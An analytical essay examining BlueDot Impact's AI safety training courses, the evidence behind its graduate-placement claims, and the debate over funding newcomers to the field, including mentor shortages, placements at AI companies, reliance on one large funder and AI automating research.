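BlueDot says on its homepage that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It does not say which graduates it followed, how many there were, how it learned about their jobs or what makes a role impactful. The homepage already gave the same percentage in March 2026, when BlueDot claimed 6,000 alumni. The figure may have come from a single group of graduates and not been updated since.

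The percentage cannot apply to everyone BlueDot has trained if the roles are mostly full-time jobs in AI safety. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, and in October 2026 Dewi Erwan, by then BlueDot's chief executive, estimated that only two to three thousand people in the world were working full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot's alumni would have to make up nearly the entire field, even though many people entered it before the courses existed or by other routes.

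The claim could still be true in several ways. BlueDot may count only people who finished a recent course, which would make the group much smaller. It may also include jobs in biosecurity, government or journalism, which would fit its broader idea of the workforce. It might also count people living on its own Career Transition Grants, though there are only 84 of these.

Based on BlueDot's earlier figures, a rate of 25% within six months is possible for a well-chosen group, but most of those people might have found similar jobs anyway. In 2025 BlueDot reported that around 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 people it had trained (20%) were in "high-impact jobs", with no time limit. Its study of its 2022 course found that 105 of 342 people (31%) had moved into AI safety within about two years, but 85 of the 105 had already planned to.

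BlueDot could make the claim much easier to check by taking everyone who finished a course in a given month, looking up their jobs six months later, and doing the same for applicants it had narrowly rejected. It already knows who finished because it issues them certificates.

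## The debate over funding newcomers to AI safety

BlueDot argues that the field has only a small fraction of the people it needs, that a set curriculum saves each newcomer months of unguided reading, and that an online course can take another student for a few hundred pounds. Open Philanthropy never published a case for BlueDot in particular, but its staff have defended the wider practice of bringing people into the field, which they call capacity building.

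In 2022, the year of the first BlueDot grant, Open Philanthropy's team for this area wrote that it had grown more confident in its past grants because the recipients seemed to be bringing in promising people "at a good rate". It therefore planned to spend less time evaluating opportunities. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a personal essay by team member Asya Bergal, is the fullest recent argument for such funding. The team, now at Coefficient Giving, had 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal names BlueDot among its biggest grantees.

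### The multiplier argument

Bergal starts from the idea that recruiting someone can do more good than working on the problem yourself. If a person with 40 working years ahead spends one of them persuading an equally able friend to enter the field, and the friend stays, the field loses one year of direct work and gains 40. But if the friend would have entered a year later anyway, the gain only offsets the loss, and if the friend is less able or soon leaves, the field may lose more than it gains. Bergal admits she has no rigorous way to compare recruiting with direct work. Her evidence mainly concerns whether programmes can change people's careers at all.

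Most of it comes from a survey in 2023, which followed a similar one in 2020. The funder asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. It did not give them a list to choose from. These are some of the answers:

| Influence | Respondents naming it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
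| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS, a research mentorship programme | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

Altogether, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours cites this result in *AI safety fieldbuilding* to support its view that AI safety would have grown much less without active recruitment. But the figure probably overstates the influence of such programmes on the field as a whole. Bergal warns that the team found some respondents through capacity-building organisations, and that people answering a funder's survey may have its grantees in mind. Eli Rose, who worked on the 2020 survey, wrote that it focused on people the team thought likely to have been influenced recently.

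The result for the online course only weakly supports BlueDot. More than 500 people had been offered places on the alignment course by the end of 2022, but only five respondents put it in their top four. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course but did not include it among the seven important influences he later ranked for Bergal.

Some of the curriculum's effect may be counted under "university groups" in the survey. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood Research, joined a Harvard group that was running its own AI Safety Fundamentals reading programme. Kaufman gave most of the credit to the people there, but the group had a ready-made syllabus because of the Cambridge course. The survey also mostly reflects the years 2020 to 2022, before BlueDot trained the great majority of its students. A new survey would be much more useful if respondents were also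 asked whether they had taken the course, to show what share of those who took it thought it important.

Bergal lists BlueDot's online programmes among the kinds of work that tend to succeed, but suspects that meeting others in person is often what makes people take a career change seriously. She suggests new projects such as retreats, workshops for policymakers and journalists, and events for mid-career professionals. She does not suggest large online courses, perhaps because BlueDot already runs them.

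### A shortage of mentors and jobs

More beginners will not help much if nobody has time to supervise them. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety in the last quarter of 2025 and concluded that technical organisations were limited mainly by a lack of senior people. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Organisations therefore look for people who can work almost independently from the start, and turn away promising candidates even when they have the money to hire them.

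They also rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust. Having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a known researcher who has, counts for more than qualifications, interviews or even publications. An online course with a weekly discussion gives graduates little chance to earn such recommendations. The report is about AI safety in general and does not criticise BlueDot, but its findings suggest that many people who finish a technical course will struggle to advance in the field.

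In a 2022 survey of 61 people described in *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, most AGI Safety Fundamentals respondents said they would next look for a job, internship or fellowship. Introductory courses now have far more places than supervised research programs. BlueDot trains thousands of people a year. According to BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, MATS had grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows by January 2026 and hoped to grow tenfold again. Not all of BlueDot's participants want to do research, but MATS also takes applicants who have never taken a BlueDot course.

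Other hiring managers have been more encouraging. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes an 80,000 Hours survey of the heads of leading organisations. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI to be hired for jobs other than technical research. They found it hardest to recruit chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI.

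These findings are compatible with those of MATS, because the value of another place on a course depends heavily on who takes it. A short course can give an experienced civil servant or operations manager a grounding in AI, which may be all they lack, but a student who wants to become an alignment researcher needs years of practice.

In February 2026, Kidd also told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains in field-building would come from recruiting more "amplifiers", people who manage, organise and support research. Founders could help too, since new organisations create jobs, though those organisations also need senior staff. BlueDot's programmes for founders are a reasonable response to this shortage, but running them is different from teaching thousands of beginners.

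MATS's evidence has limits. John Teichman, who conducted the 2025 interviews, presented them as impressions rather than a quantitative study, and spoke to fewer people in governance. MATS also runs the kind of fellowships that the report recommends. In a May 2024 study, yams, Jones and colleagues found that small technical organisations mainly wanted researchers who could run experiments, while those with 10 to 30 staff ranked amplifiers first. Teichman told a reader that MATS had not formally checked how well that study had held up.

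Employers could settle much of the argument by publishing, each year and for each type of job, how many applicants met their standard and how many they hired. If technical research already has ten qualified applicants for every opening, training more beginners for it would mostly produce rejections. A course that prepares experienced people for policy and operations jobs could still do a lot of good if employers are leaving those jobs unfilled.

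### Standards and range of views

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, has a more basic worry about growth. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, he wrote that much capacity-building work undermines what other such work has achieved. He thought some of it was predictably very good for the world and some predictably very bad. He distinguished between programmes that put people where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power themselves, and programmes that put them where the main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately.

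By Habryka's test, BlueDot's placements would fall on both sides, since some alumni work at AI companies and others at the British government's AI Security Institute. Habryka himself did not say where BlueDot belongs.

Bergal accepts that capacity building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to a broad audience, putting off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who damage the field. She cites Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor later convicted of fraud, as an example of this harm. She thinks the benefits have outweighed the harms, but she describes this as an overall personal judgement and does not try to answer every critic.

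The little evidence on BlueDot's standards is favourable. Between its two alignment rounds in 2024, the share of participants who produced a project rated as high quality almost doubled. But BlueDot's own staff rated the projects, and even if students are taught well, the field could still lower its standards as thousands of them enter it. Outside reviewers could grade projects from several years without knowing which year each came from.

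The range of views is a separate problem. In *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025), an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, BlueDot's product manager discussed how the organization tries to counter elitism, exclusion and echo chambers. Its newer teaching covers terrorism using AI-designed weapons, concentration of wealth and power, and the loss of human oversight in situations such as fast-moving warfare. The 2021 course was much narrower and mostly covered AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. The broader material should appeal to people with different politics and professional backgrounds. The podcast's host had worked for BlueDot as a facilitator, so the interview was a friendly setting.

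A course can cover more risks without giving more attention to people who think the risks are exaggerated. The Cambridge organisers raised this concern themselves. After their 2021 course, eight times as many respondents reported becoming more worried about AI as reported becoming less worried. Either good arguments or a one-sided reading list could explain that result. BlueDot could ask participants the same questions before and after a course to see whether they disagree with each other less afterwards. It could also give some cohorts stronger sceptical readings and see whether the result changes.

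### Sending people to AI companies

Some people who learn about AI safety go to work for the companies building the most powerful systems, and BlueDot counts these jobs as successes. A commenter on Bergal's post feared that this kind of training shortens the time available to make AI safe. Another wrote that earlier capacity building on AI risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This commenter was unsure whether the three companies should count, but thought that if they did, capacity building had probably done much more harm than good so far.

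Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He replied that such broad accounting must also include the benefits, such as a public record of people taking the risks seriously for many years. Bergal gave similar reasons, and doubted that the movement had sped up AI enough to greatly reduce the time for useful preparation. She thought that without the movement, society would face the same dangers but understand them less. She also expected new programmes to speed up AI far less than early ones had, because so many other people and so much other money have since entered the industry.

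The best available figures are from MATS. A commenter from the programme wrote that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works on capabilities, or making AI more powerful. They guessed that a new safety researcher does enough good to offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps ten. If even the lower guess is right, a training programme would have to produce more than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher to do net harm in this way. But the commenter gave no calculation for either guess, and MATS selects its fellows much more carefully than BlueDot selects its students.

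Another commenter used made-up numbers to defend training. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. This is reassuring only if the ratio is what matters. If the main danger is too little time, 500 more people working on capabilities could still do harm.

It is also hard to say which jobs count as safety work. Research that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably can also make it a better product, which earns the company more money to build the next one. One commenter thought such research might do more harm than good unless its methods also work on much more capable systems. People who hold this view would object to many of the jobs that BlueDot and MATS count in their favour.

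BlueDot has not published a breakdown like MATS's. It could list how many graduates work at AI companies and on which teams, then check again a few years later to see how many moved from safety to capabilities. The course's effect would still depend on where those graduates would have gone without it. On most views, it is a gain if the course leads a programmer who was already about to join an AI company to join its safety team. The effect is harder to judge when someone enters the industry after never having considered it before the course.

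### One large funder

Bergal's list of her team's biggest grantees includes BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and MATS. A newcomer could therefore take a course, get careers advice and find a research mentor through three organisations funded by Coefficient Giving, and then perhaps get a job at Redwood Research, which it also funds. Much of the evidence in this debate also comes from Coefficient Giving or organisations it funds. This doesn't make the evidence false, and MATS's findings complicate the case for training more beginners. But few of the people best placed to judge these programmes are financially independent of them.

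Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety in 2024, told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that many useful projects would find it much harder to raise money if Open Philanthropy got into serious trouble. She said it therefore has to be more cautious than many of its grantees. Open Philanthropy once considered publishing the grants it turned down, with its reasons, but dropped the idea as too demanding, so outsiders can't compare BlueDot with the courses Open Philanthropy might have funded instead.

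The funder has acknowledged a similar problem in its separate programme for effective giving and careers, which reported in 2025 that talent programmes had few alternative funders. The following year, the programme's first open call for careers organisations drew 474 applications, according to Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026). The programme chose to fund 28 of them, and Coefficient Giving's other funds expected to support up to 16 more. Even if all of those grants go ahead, more than 90% of the applicants will need to find funding elsewhere.

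New wealth from AI companies may increase funding without making it more independent. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving was a favourite of Anthropic executives and likely to be one of two main channels for the new giving, along with the OpenAI Foundation. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that the expected money depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, and worried that independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on those companies' share prices. Courses could face the same problem if donors whose fortunes depend on an AI company pay to train people who might work for it, regulate it or campaign against it.

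One defence of the present arrangement is that general support leaves BlueDot free to choose its own curriculum, and its experts disagreed about strategy when it rewrote its courses in 2025. A committed funder also lets it plan several years ahead. There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy told BlueDot what to teach, but even without instructions, an organisation that gets most of its money from one funder has an obvious reason to avoid upsetting it.

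BlueDot could help by naming the donors behind the roughly $36 million it has raised since late 2025. If several funders with different views independently chose to support it, that would answer much of the concern. Coefficient Giving could publish a list of the training programmes it has rejected, with their permission, so that others could check whether programmes with unpopular views fared worse than equally good ones with familiar views.

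### Automated research

The multiplier argument assumes that a recruit will have a long career. A commenter on Bergal's post expected that about half the people who started in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. The commenter expected AI to surpass top human experts by 2028 and would now give less priority to the early stages of training people.

Cotra's forecast is a little slower. She thinks that AI will probably be able to outdo the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. She did not argue against training newcomers, but she thinks her organisation should prepare to spend much more of its budget on AI systems that do the work. She suggested tracking that spending separately and regularly testing which grantees' work AI could take over. Courses would then compete for money with AI labour as well as human researchers.

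Someone who takes a course in early 2027 and finds a research job a year later might have only a few months to do useful work on the commenter's forecast, and perhaps three to five years on Cotra's. But a short course costs little. Even the highest estimate of the 2022 course's cost per person it may have redirected is less than a researcher's annual salary, so a year or two of good work could justify the expense. A doctorate begun in 2027 would be a much riskier investment.

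Bergal thinks that short timelines mainly weaken the case for programmes aimed at schoolchildren. In her experience, many other newcomers, including some university students, have begun useful work within a year of getting involved. The commenter also conceded that the objection applies much less to policy and communications. One reason, according to Cotra, is that AI might help draft an agreement between the United States and China, but people from both governments would probably still have to meet, discuss it and approve it.

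In technical work, automation may make the shortage of mentors worse. Employers told MATS that experienced engineers notice when AI has designed software badly, while junior engineers often accept the result and produce code that someone must later rewrite. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical tasks and more people with good judgement about what to work on. People have usually developed that judgement in junior jobs, so beginners would have fewer places to get the extra experience they would need to be useful.

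This makes the case for BlueDot's governance course stronger than the case for its technical one, and favours students who already have experience in another field. BlueDot and employers could test that by recording how long graduates take to produce their first useful work and whether junior hiring falls from year to year. A funder could also give some experienced researchers a budget for AI systems and others the same amount to hire and train newcomers, then ask independent reviewers to judge what each group produced.
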